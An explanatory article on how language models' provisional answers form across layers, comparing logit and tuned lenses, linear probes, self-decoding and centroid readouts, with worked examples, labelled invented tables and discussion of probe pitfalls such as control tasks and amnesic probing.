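# Where Language Models Settle on Answers Across Layers: Probing Compared with Self-Decoding

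## What does it mean for a model to settle on an answer at a layer?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, picks one piece, appends it and runs again. The model computes these probabilities in a few dozen stages, called layers, and researchers can read off a provisional answer after any of them. Loosely speaking, a model "settles" on an answer at the layer where the provisional answer stops changing. The word has several meanings, though, and a model can settle in one sense but not in another.

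### From tokens to a probability

The pieces of text are called tokens, and they can be words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. Models split text differently. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) notes that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. A model turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through its layers. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (Hu, 2026) describes six open models with 7 to 21 billion parameters, 24 to 36 layers, vectors of 2,880 to 4,096 numbers, and vocabularies of about 128,000 to 201,000 tokens.

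Each layer has two parts. Attention lets the vector at one position take in information from its own position and earlier ones, never from later ones. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it, so that after layer l the vector at a given position is

h(l) = h(l−1) + attention(l) + MLP(l)

The vector h(l) is the hidden state after layer l, and the running sum that carries it upward is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, think of the stream as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it. They note that information stays in the stream until another layer deletes it, and they saw hints that some attention heads and MLP neurons delete information by reading a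 component and writing back its negative.

After the last layer, the model rescales the hidden state (normalisation) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which gives one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three tokens become 67%, 24% and 9%. Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities, so an answer can lose its lead either because a later layer subtracts it from the hidden state or because a later layer raises a rival's score further. In the second case, the hidden state still contains a trace of the old answer.

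The model generates the first new token from the last position of the prompt, which can draw on everything before it. Laubrock (2026) points out in *Represented but misread* that when a prompt gives a text and then asks about it, information about the text can reach the answer only through the positions that follow the text. Most studies of where answers form therefore read the hidden state at the last prompt position at each layer.

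### A loop whose answer is 5

The fullest study of this kind is by Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing to Resolution*. They gave 16 models short Python programs and asked for the result, which was always a single digit, and they ran every program to know the right one. The study has a first version from June 2026 and a later, more cautious revision; the figures here come from the revision. One of their programs comes down to this, without the function around it:

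```
a, b = 3, 4
for i in range(4):
    a, b = b, a + 1
```

Each pass sets a to the old value of b, and b to one more than the old value of a. The pairs (a, b) are (3,4), (4,4), (4,5), (5,5), (5,6), and the program returns a, so the answer is 5. The prompt shows the program, followed by a comment that ends right before the answer digit.

To get the next token right, the model has to produce the 5 in a single pass through its layers, without writing down the intermediate pairs. It cannot copy the digit, since no 5 occurs in the program. The value of b is 5 after two updates, and the value of a is 5 after three, so a 5 read halfway up the network could be either the final answer or an intermediate value. The natural mistakes are 4, from stopping too early, and 6, from returning b.

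### Two ways to read a layer

A probe is a separate classifier that researchers train to predict the answer from a model's hidden states, using many prompts with known answers. It is usually linear, so it can only weight the numbers in the state and add them up. If a probe correctly predicts the answer 5 from the state at layer 10 of a program it was not trained on, the state contains information about that answer in a simple form. Probes can also predict other targets, such as whether an answer will be correct. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports a probe that does this for code, using the hidden state at the last token of a programming prompt, before the model writes anything. A probe does not show whether the model's own layers use the same information. Laubrock's probes recovered the truth of negated statements at or near ceiling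 in every model, but several base models, which had been trained only to continue text, did not use that information in their answers.

Self-decoding uses the model itself to read an answer from a hidden state. A researcher copies the state from one run into another at the same layer, and the remaining layers turn it into an answer. In the variant that Chen and colleagues use, context-stripped decoding (CSD), the receiving prompt keeps the question's ending but lacks the program, so a 5 has to come from the transferred state. Transfers of this general kind often fail. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes moving states from runs with written-out reasoning into runs where the model answered directly. On average, 17% of the states recovered the answer in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B. The logit lens and the tuned lens skip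 the remaining layers, so they take less computation. The logit lens applies the final normalisation and unembedding to an earlier state, and the tuned lens first adds a small trained correction.

### Four meanings of "settled"

The readings below are invented. They show the digit each readout might produce at six layers of four imaginary models given the loop program. Each model has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27.

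| Invented model | Readout | Layer 3 | Layer 8 | Layer 13 | Layer 18 | Layer 23 | Layer 27 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Probe | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A | Self-decoding | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | Probe | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| B | Self-decoding | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C | Probe | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| C | Self-decoding | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
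| D | Probe | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| D | Self-decoding | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

"Settled" can mean that the answer is present in the state. Chen and colleagues call this availability and test it with a linear probe. By this standard, models A, B and C all have the 5 by layer 8. Model C is an awkward case because its probe finds the 5 through the last layer, but the model still outputs 4. This also happens in real models. In one test reported in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the last layer found the right answer in 73.9% of the trials in which the model chose a wrong one, 37 times the chance rate.

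It can also mean that the model can use the answer, in that its own remaining layers can turn the state into a 5. Chen and colleagues call this readiness. Model A reaches it by layer 18, model B by layer 13, and model C never does. The gap between presence and use shows most clearly when researchers interfere with the state. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examines small models that process nested brackets. Probes could recover the nesting depth, the distance, and the bracket on top of the stack. Removing the directions that encoded depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, but blocking attention to the top-of-stack bracket ruined it.

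In *The Shape of Wisdom*, Rana (2026) tested whether models use the answer information in their hidden states, with factual questions such as which country a person is a citizen of. For each answer and layer, Rana averaged the hidden states of all the questions that had received that answer to get the answer's centroid. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of questions whose hidden states were nearest their own answer's centroid jumped from 32% at layer 14 to 71% at layer 15. Rana then took questions that the model had got wrong and shifted their hidden states by the vector from the wrong answer's centroid to the right one's. Before the jump, this corrected at most 1% of them. At 90% of the depth, it corrected 83% to 97%, depending on the model, while random shifts of the same size corrected 2% to 4%.

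Just below the jump, the four models' answers were already partly readable (28% to 35%, compared with 6% to 8% for shuffled answers), but pushing the state towards the right answer had almost no effect. Rana concedes that the late shifts are large and close enough to the output that they might simply write the answer in, so the sudden onset of the effect is better evidence than the high success rate near the final layer.

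In a third sense, a model has settled when the reading no longer changes. Hu defines the settling layer this way, as the layer from which the top prediction matches the final one and stays that way. *Lexical Reference Frames* (2026) defines a settling depth by counting back from the last layer for as long as the reading agrees with the model's top token. Both definitions can be applied only once the final output is known. At layer 18, both readouts give 5 for models A and B, and those readings don't show that B will end on 6. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) documents a real case in Llama-3.2-3B, where a wrong count, 14, appeared at layer 11, disappeared at layer 12 and returned at layer 22, and the MLP at layer 26 then fixed it in place.

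The layer at which a model settles also depends on the readout. In an example from *Lexical Reference Frames*, three readouts of the same position in OLMo3-7B, a 32-layer model, eventually give the same token. Among the layers listed, one readout gives it from layer 16, another from layer 20, and the logit lens only from layer 24. A claim that a model settles at layer 20 is therefore incomplete without the readout. Probabilities can also keep changing after the top token has stabilized. *The Depth of a Prediction* (Riccio and Maturo, 2026) tracked how improbable each word of a text looked from layer to layer. Across ten models, 60% to 89% of words completed 90% of their total change in improbability only in the top fifth of the network.

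Finally, people say "settled" when they mean that the model has the correct answer. Unlike the other senses, this one depends on a standard outside the model, here the result of running the program. Convergence is poor evidence of correctness. Under self-decoding, Model C gives the same wrong answer at every layer. Rana's states gathered around the answer the model gave, whether or not it was right. Near the top layers, the centroids identified the given answer for 86% to 94% of questions and the true answer for 61% to 75%.

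Model D is the opposite case, since its answer keeps changing until the last layer, where it is correct. Chen and colleagues found a more extreme version in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the model they studied most closely. For 8,255 of the 24,300 programs it was given, the probe and CSD never both gave the right digit at the same layer. The model still output the right answer for 1,460 of these, or 17.7%, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. It probably used the program text for some of those answers. CSD removes that text, so a failure to self-decode does not prove that the model had no way to get the answer.

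### What a final accuracy score leaves out

An accuracy score uses only the last column of the table. A and D therefore get the same score, as do B and C, even though B had a usable 5 and lost it while C never had one.

The same thing happens with real programs. Chen and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on several families of programs, including multi-step arithmetic and nested function calls. Excluding the few programs in which the probe never found the answer, their counts imply an accuracy of about 32% on both, but two kinds of failure occurred at different rates. In 35.6% of the arithmetic programs and 28.9% of the nested calls, both readouts agreed on the right digit at some layer but the output was wrong. In 26.7% of the arithmetic programs and 39.6% of the nested calls, the readouts never agreed on the right digit and the late CSD readings didn't clearly favour any digit. Someone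 who wanted to repair the model would need to know which of these had happened, and accuracy alone doesn't show that.

Telling such cases apart usually means scoring each run, for instance by the model's confidence, and checking how well the score separates one kind from another. The standard measure is the AUC, short for area under the curve. Google's *Classification*, an introductory page on such measures, defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen positive example ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose the invented models had these confidences, with a right output as the positive case:

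- Right outputs: A at 0.9 and D at 0.6.
- Wrong outputs: B at 0.7 and C at 0.2.
- The right output scores higher in three of the four possible pairs (D against B is the exception), so the AUC is 0.75.

An AUC of 1 means the score separates the two groups perfectly, 0.5 means it does no better than a coin toss, and a value below 0.5 means it tends to rank the cases the wrong way round. AUC is calculated without a cut-off between high and low scores, so it does not show where to put one. Rana used it to measure how well scores separate two kinds of wrong answer, near misses, where the model picked the right option once it saw a list, and real gaps in knowledge. The model's confidence reached an AUC of only 0.49 to 0.66. Ranking the right answer's centroid by its closeness to the hidden state did better, at 0.75 to 0.82, but unlike confidence, it requires knowing the right answer beforehand.

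## How does the provisional answer change with depth?

The oldest way to follow an answer through the layers is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, introduced with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. With U for the unembedding matrix, the provisional probabilities after layer l are

softmax( U · norm( h(l) ) )

The logit lens is named after "logits", the usual word for the scores that go into the softmax. It needs no training, and at the last layer it gives the model's actual output.

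### The logit lens and its repair

The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers. On a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, its top tokens in the early layers were sometimes nonsense and sometimes shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech. The guesses improved in later layers. After "an aut", the top token changed from an early "oreceptor" to the correct "oregressive". After "175", it changed from an early "million" to a comma, although the text has "billion". By the middle layers, the final top token usually ranked high in the vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, even when it was not yet first.

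The change seemed less gradual in one example, where the phrase "when people say plasma" had appeared once in the prompt and was about to appear again. GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma", but the word appeared in the lens output only in the very last layers. The model must have kept enough information about the word to reproduce it. Either the lens could not decode that information, or the information stayed at the earlier position until a late layer copied it. nostalgebraist warned that the lens shows only some of what is in the hidden states.

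*LensLapse* (2026), which presents a browser tool for the logit lens, applies the tool to Pythia-70M, a six-layer model, with the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of". The top token is "business" after layer 3, "capital" after layer 4 and "Tokyo" after layers 5 and 6. Even after the final layer, "Tokyo" has a probability of only 8%.

The logit lens works only if early and late layers use roughly the same coordinates. They often do, because each layer adds to a running sum, but this isn't guaranteed. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top prediction in more than half the layers was often the input token.

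They also found that the logit lens is biased. Averaged over a large body of text, a good readout should give each token about as much probability as the finished model does. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average distribution differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits in most layers, measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. By comparison, the final outputs of the 160-million-parameter and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models differ by 0.0068 bits. Because the lens's bias is so large, a researcher can't tell whether a word near the top of the list comes from the hidden state or from the lens.

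The final hidden state is h(l) plus everything that the later layers add. The logit lens treats that second part as zero. Belrose and colleagues replaced it with a trained correction, which makes the tuned lens:

softmax( U · norm( A(l) · h(l) + b(l) ) )

Each layer l has its own matrix A(l), which translates from that layer's coordinates to those of the last layer, and its own vector b(l), which approximates what the later layers add on average. Training keeps the model fixed and adjusts A(l) and b(l) to minimize the KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the model's final distribution. Because the target is the model's final prediction, whether or not it is correct, training does not reward the lens for learning facts that the model lacks. The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted text better in every model family that Belrose and colleagues tried. When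 they erased the directions that mattered most to the lens from the model's hidden states, the model's output also tended to suffer disproportionately.

However, training against the final output makes a tuned lens's early readings ambiguous. If the lens shows the final answer at layer 10, the state may already contain that answer, or it may contain only clues from which the lens has learned to predict it. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) reports that on prompts with unspoken intermediate steps, the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the output.

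Researchers still use both lenses, though both were first run on small, old models. Much of the evidence about depth depends on one or the other.

### Early guesses and their replacement

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, used tuned lenses to measure how often early readings survive. They gave GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B Wikipedia passages cut off at random points, and compared the top token at each layer with the final one. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top tokens were among the ten most frequent tokens in Wikipedia, compared with only about a third of the final predictions. Later layers replaced almost 80% of these early common tokens, and nearly all the first-layer top tokens that were rare (outside the thousand most frequent). Overall, 60% to 80% of early top tokens were replaced by the final layer, a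 pattern Gupta and colleagues call "guess-then-refine".

The tokens that rank first in early layers are mostly function words and punctuation. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which both have 32 layers, determiners such as "the" first ranked top around layer 5 on average, and nouns, verbs and adjectives closer to layer 20. The order was similar when Gupta and colleagues counted from the last time a token rose to the top, so the early tokens did not just rank first briefly. Still, if the reading at layer 5 is "the" for most prompts, it will match the final answer whenever the model ends on "the". An early match of this kind is weak evidence that the model has worked anything out.

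Recalling facts took more layers. Among questions that the models answered correctly, one-token answers first became the top prediction around layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 in Llama3-8B. For longer answers, the first token needed about 25 layers in both models, but later tokens needed fewer. In three-token answers, such as "New York City", Pythia-6.9B needed about 27 layers for the first token, 20 for the second and 12 for the third. When the models recalled a wrong fact, longer answers did not need extra layers.

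The model may not really "guess" common words in its early layers. Gupta and colleagues argue that guessing frequent words is the best strategy when there is little context. But a lens could learn the same strategy in training if the hidden states it receives contain little information about the next token. The logit lens, by contrast, shows mostly rare tokens in the early layers. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens failing in those layers, where its output may be close to arbitrary and therefore mostly rare tokens, since most of the vocabulary is rare. To check the tuned lens, they retrained it with "the" given a thousandth of its usual weight, and "the" was still the second most common top token in the early layers. This is decent evidence that the hidden states themselves favour common words, although the test covered only one token.

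In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) used nearly the same instrument but described the process very differently. They trained lenses for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and measured how often a lens's top token at a given layer matched the model's final token. The logit lens's match rate was about 1% across roughly the first fifth of the layers. The trained lens's match rate at the first layer was about 20% by one of their figures and 28% to 33% by another. Over the next three fifths of the network, the trained lens rose to about 56% while the logit lens stayed between 3% and 10%. The logit lens reached 30% to 50% only in the last fifth. Lombardo and colleagues conclude that information about the final token is present from the earliest layers, in directions that the unembedding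 does not read.

These two accounts conflict less than they seem to. If later layers replace 60% to 80% of the early top tokens, they keep 20% to 40%, which is close to Lombardo and colleagues' first-layer figures. Neither result means that the model has an answer at layer 1. The state there reflects little beyond the current token, but that token alone is often enough for a fair guess at the next one. For example, "the" often follows "of".

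### Stages of inference

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted single layers of GPT-2 and Pythia models, or swapped two neighbouring layers, without retraining. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original top predictions. Changes to the first layer were catastrophic and changes near the end often did serious harm, but changes to the middle layers did little, and swapping hurt less than deleting. The order of the middle layers seems to matter little, which suggests that they are not a strict sequence of steps in which each needs the previous one's result.

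From these experiments and from readings of five model families, Lad and colleagues propose four stages:

- Early layers join tokens into words and names.
- Up to about the middle, layers build features of meaning. Linear probes for whether a word such as "bank" has the same sense in two sentences do best here, but the logit lens still spreads its probability over many tokens.
- From about the middle, the logit lens distribution narrows and approaches the final one. Neurons that raise the scores of particular tokens become common, with a peak at around 85% of the depth.
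- In the last layers, neurons that lower the scores of particular tokens outnumber them and clear away features that the prediction no longer needs.

The boundary between the second and third stages depends heavily on the logit lens. Lad and colleagues take its flat readings in the first half of the layers to mean that the model has made little progress towards a prediction. However, Lombardo and colleagues used trained lenses and found steady progress through layers where the logit lens showed almost none. The two teams used partly different models, so this doesn't refute Lad and colleagues' interpretation, but the second stage may seem inactive mainly because the logit lens can't detect the progress made there.

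The rise and fall of the two kinds of neuron is more robust, because Lad and colleagues identified the neurons from the model's weights rather than its states. It fits with Lombardo and colleagues' finding that the additions to the hidden state grow up to tenfold in the last stretch of layers and concentrate on fewer directions. In deeper models, most of the extra layers are in the long middle stretch, where one candidate gradually pulls ahead of the others. Lombardo and colleagues did not intervene on the models, so their account of what each stretch does remains an interpretation.

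### A jump within one layer

Rana read states by their distance from answer centroids rather than through the vocabulary. Each centroid is the average state, at the last prompt position, of questions that got the same answer. The study used 2,256 facts from Wikidata with only 62 possible answers (24 countries, 16 cities, 12 languages and 10 sports), so that many questions shared an answer.

Rana built the centroids from questions about half of the people, towns, films and companies and tested them on the other half. For each test question, the readout picks the nearest centroid among answers of the same kind. (Before measuring distances, Rana rescaled the states, because a few very large dimensions would otherwise have decided every comparison.) Readability, the share of questions for which this picks the answer that the model gave, jumped within a single layer in all four models:

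| Model | Layers | Layer of the jump | Depth of the jump | Readability one layer earlier | Readability at the jump | Peak readability | Wrong answers corrected by a move at 90% depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 15 | 47% | 32% | 71% | 94% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 20 | 71% | 28% | 67% | 92% | 94% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 26 | 62% | 35% | 83% | 92% | 97% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 10 | 62% | 35% | 74% | 86% | 83% |

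Two controls show how much of this the method would find without the model. Shuffling the answers among questions of the same kind gave the 6% to 8% readability mentioned earlier. When Rana replaced the hidden states with vectors made only from the spelling of the question, readability was 11% to 18%, because spelling can hint at the answer, as with a Japanese-looking name. Readability before the jump was 20% to 55%, higher than in either control, but it did not grow as the jump approached. Rana suspects that this early signal comes from the model's general information about the name, before it retrieves the fact itself.

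The centroids also capture more than the output word. In Llama-3.1-8B, at 90% of the depth, centroids built from one type of question, such as those about people, identified the answers to other types, such as those about towns or films, 91% of the time. Rana then removed the unembedding directions of all 62 answer names from every state, and readability stayed at 94%. The logit lens scores a token by comparing the state with that token's unembedding direction, so it would not have been able to tell the 62 answers apart after this removal. One readout can therefore fail to detect an answer that another detects almost every time.

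The last column of the table comes from Rana's shifts of wrongly answered questions, which follow a simple formula:

h' = h + c(right) − c(given)

Here c(given) is the centroid of the wrong answer and c(right) is the centroid of the right one. The move almost never worked before the jump but nearly always worked late in the network. At 90% of the depth, moving towards a randomly chosen third answer also made the model give that answer in 82% to 95% of cases.

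Size alone does not seem to explain why later moves correct more wrong answers. Moves do get longer with depth because the centroids drift apart, growing from 3–5% of the state's length in early layers to 42–49% near the end. Rana therefore compared moves of similar size on either side of the jump. Just before it, a full move of 5–8% of the state's length corrected 0–1% of wrong answers. At the first tested depth at or after the jump, a half move of 6–8% corrected 4–16%. In Llama-3.2-1B, Rana also enlarged the early moves to 44% of the state's length. These corrected at most 4% of wrong answers, the same as random moves of that size, whereas a move of 17% at the layer of the jump corrected 36%.

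So size does not explain why the early moves fail. But corrections of 4% to 16% are far below 97%, and later moves worked more often. The centroids' influence on the output builds up over many layers, even though their readability jumps in a single layer.

Rana suggests that interventions before the jump may fail because the answer reaches the last position only at the layer where the jump occurs, and overwrites anything a researcher added there earlier. Rana did not test this. If it is right, the model may have assembled the answer gradually elsewhere in the prompt before the jump. Attention can copy information from one position to another in a single layer, as it may have done with "plasma" in GPT-2. A reading at the last position therefore can't show whether the model formed the answer suddenly or only copied it there at that layer.

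### Gradual or sudden?

For short factual questions, the evidence suggests that the answer appears suddenly at the last position, then strengthens slowly across later layers. For ordinary text, the average reading changes gradually. Part of this difference comes from how researchers measure the change.

Rana's data also show an abrupt change in how tightly the questions cluster, but it is less dramatic than the change in readability. Rana measured tightness as the average squared distance of the cluster centroids from their common centre, divided by the average squared distance of the questions from their own centroid. Tightness rose 16- to 25-fold from its lowest to its highest value. On a logarithmic scale, the two steps into and out of the jump layer accounted for 16% to 32% of this rise, compared with 5% to 13% if the rise had been even. Tightness then kept rising for about ten layers.

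Readability makes changes look more abrupt than they are because it depends only on which centroid is nearest. If a state moves steadily from Chile's centroid towards Argentina's, its nearest centroid switches in one step at the halfway point. A lens's top token also switches in one step when one token's probability gradually overtakes another's.

A smooth average curve for running text can hide an abrupt change in every individual case. If one answer appeared abruptly at layer 12, another at layer 13 and so on, the average would still change smoothly. Lad and colleagues averaged over a million tokens, and they warn that this may obscure effects specific to certain kinds of token. Rana's questions resemble one another closely, which may be why so many of them changed at the same layer.

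The readout method affects the layer where the answer first appears, as well as the shape of the curve. With a tuned lens, Gupta and colleagues could first read one-token facts in Llama3-8B at about layer 20, whereas Rana used centroids to detect the answer in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B at layer 15. The questions and prompts also differed, so the five-layer gap is only suggestive. Even with the same readout, results vary between models. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) uses the logit lens to compare the probabilities of possible next words in RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, and finds that they change more gradually from layer to layer in Pythia.

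Even within Rana's study, the results varied with the kind of answer. Readability jumped by 41 to 52 percentage points for countries, cities and languages but by only 7 to 19 for sports. Sports are the only answers that are not names, but there are also only ten of them, all from a single type of question, so Rana could not tell which of these differences caused the smaller jump.

On multiple-choice questions, the provisional answer changes in two steps. Gupta and colleagues found that the permitted answers, such as the letters A to D, rose to the top of the token ranking in roughly the first half of the network. The later layers then chose between them, and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the leading letter kept changing. To check this without a lens, they copied hidden states from a sentiment task, where the answer is "positive" or "negative", into runs on MMLU questions. Pythia-6.9B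 still answered with a letter when the states were copied at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they were copied at a later one. The layer where this switch happened matched the tuned lens's estimate well in three models but not in Llama3-8B. In that model, "neutral" ranked among the top tokens although it was not an option, and the lens placed the switch too late.

Calculations also produce intermediate values, which are correct but are not the answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which replaces the later layers with their average effect on present and future outputs, estimated from a thousand prompts. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence. At one position in that sentence, the lens showed "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine",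 then "seven", and in the final layers the next piece of the sentence, because the model had to write that instead of the result. Rana tested questions that ask for a single fact, not multi-step reasoning, so the one-layer jump may not carry over to problems like the loop program, where 5 can be an intermediate value before it is the answer.

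## What does a linear probe show, and how can it mislead?

A linear probe learns from labelled examples how the hidden state represents each answer, so it can find answers that the model's own unembedding does not decode. But it can also find information that the model never uses, or compute an answer that the model itself has not computed.

### Training a probe

At layer l, the probe computes

softmax( W · h(l) + b )

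W has one row of weights for each possible answer, and b has one constant for each. An answer's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the state, plus that answer's constant. With eleven possible answers and a state of 4,096 numbers, W contains 45,056 weights. Statisticians call this multinomial logistic regression. Training adjusts only W and b, not the language model, to give the right labels higher probabilities. It usually penalizes large weights to keep the probe from fitting chance patterns in the training examples. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on new questions.

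Chen and colleagues trained a separate probe for every combination of model, layer and family of programs. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B has 28 layers, so it needed 168 probes to cover the six program families. They generated the training programs separately from the test programs. The label was the result of running the program, whatever the model answered, so each probe tests whether the correct digit is readable at that layer.

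Each probe has eleven classes, one for each of the ten digits and a residual class for everything else. For examples of the residual class, Chen and colleagues generated programs of the same kinds whose answers had more than one digit. Without this class, the ten digit probabilities would add up to 1 for every state, so the probe would predict a digit even if the state contained nothing about one. Some of those predictions would be right by chance, mostly in early layers. With the residual class, a reading can be the right digit, a wrong digit or no digit yet.

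The residual class is of limited help because a trained classifier predicts the most frequent label when a state is uninformative. Chen and colleagues made the residual class about as large as the average digit class, but in several families the answers are unevenly spread. Loop answers, for instance, are mostly between 3 and 6. In such a family, the classifier defaults to a common digit instead of the residual class.

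At the best layer, the probes were right for 80.09% of programs on average across the 16 models and six families, ranging from 44.3% to 97.9%. (One passage in the study's first version calls this an average over all layers, but the range matches the best-layer figures given elsewhere.) In the first version, average accuracy by family ranged from 94.2% for programs that only pass a value along to 63.3% for nested function calls. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the best layers were all between 23 and 26. Average accuracy in the first 15% of the layers was between 20% and 72%, depending on the model and family. The 72% is suspicious because the model has hardly begun to process the program by then.

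### The probe may do the task itself

A probe trained on thousands of sums might learn to add. People often assume that a linear probe is too simple for this, but it isn't. Suppose the state encodes three numbers as quantities, so that a weighted sum of its entries gives their total, s. Give each digit k the score

2ks − k²

This score is linear in s and highest for the digit closest to s. One of Chen and colleagues' simplest programs adds 1, 3 and 2, so s = 6. The digits 5, 6 and 7 then score 35, 36 and 35, and the probe picks 6 even if the model has never added the numbers. The loop program has a similar shortcut. After four passes, the returned value is always 2 more than the starting value of `a`, so a probe could get 5 from the starting value 3 even if the state contains no trace of the loop.

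A linear probe cannot make the weight it gives one input depend on the value of another. It therefore could not generally read a condition and two candidate values and pick the value from the right branch, though a probe with a hidden layer could. The main reason to prefer linear probes is that when one succeeds, the model has probably done more of the computation itself.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They used ELMo, an early language model, and trained probes to label each word's part of speech, with 45 possible labels. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it fixed wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well on this only by recognising words and memorising their labels. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on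 the control task:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger probe gains only 0.1 points over the linear probe on the real task but more than 21 on the random one. Its high accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's, though the linear probe also memorised a lot.

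Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Linear probes did slightly better on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read in the first layer, which helps a probe memorise. Probe accuracy can therefore rise or fall across layers because memorising becomes easier or harder, even if the model's progress on the task doesn't change.

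Later work disputes how to build the control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that giving each word a fixed random label rewards pure memorisation and makes the control unlike language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels comes from the probe alone. Its method scored 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with a measure of how compactly the labels can be encoded given the states, which also reflects the effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy.

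A control is most useful when it targets a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* trains probes to predict which transferred states will produce the right answer. States from early in the written reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting a state's position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their shuffled versions, by an average AUC difference of 0.284 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. For the code study, a similar control could assign random answers to combinations of starting values and measure how well a probe learns them.

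### The model may not use what the probe finds

Even if a probe only extracts information the model already encodes, the model may not use that information in its answer. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by training small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs in the past tense. Since tense never varied, it could not help with the task. They then probed the networks for tense on other sentences. In one typical network, the probe was 82.8% accurate, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same amount of data with mixed tenses and 50% for guessing.

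Much of this information came from the word vectors that the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, tense accuracy in that type of network fell to about 63% but was still similar whether or not tense had varied in training. They also trained networks on strings of letters where only the first letter mattered, and inserted a "c" at random in half the strings. Probes detected the "c" well above chance, though less well when the network had smaller hidden states. Networks with spare capacity seem to keep information that their task doesn't require.

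A more direct test is to remove the information and see how the model's predictions change. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, a model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They trained a linear probe to detect a grammatical property in BERT's final hidden states, removed the directions the probe used, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until no probe could beat guessing the most common label, then had BERT predict words from the altered states. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions instead. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly.

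| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
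| End of phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could find the starts and ends of phrases quite well, but removing that information did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much damage removing each property did.

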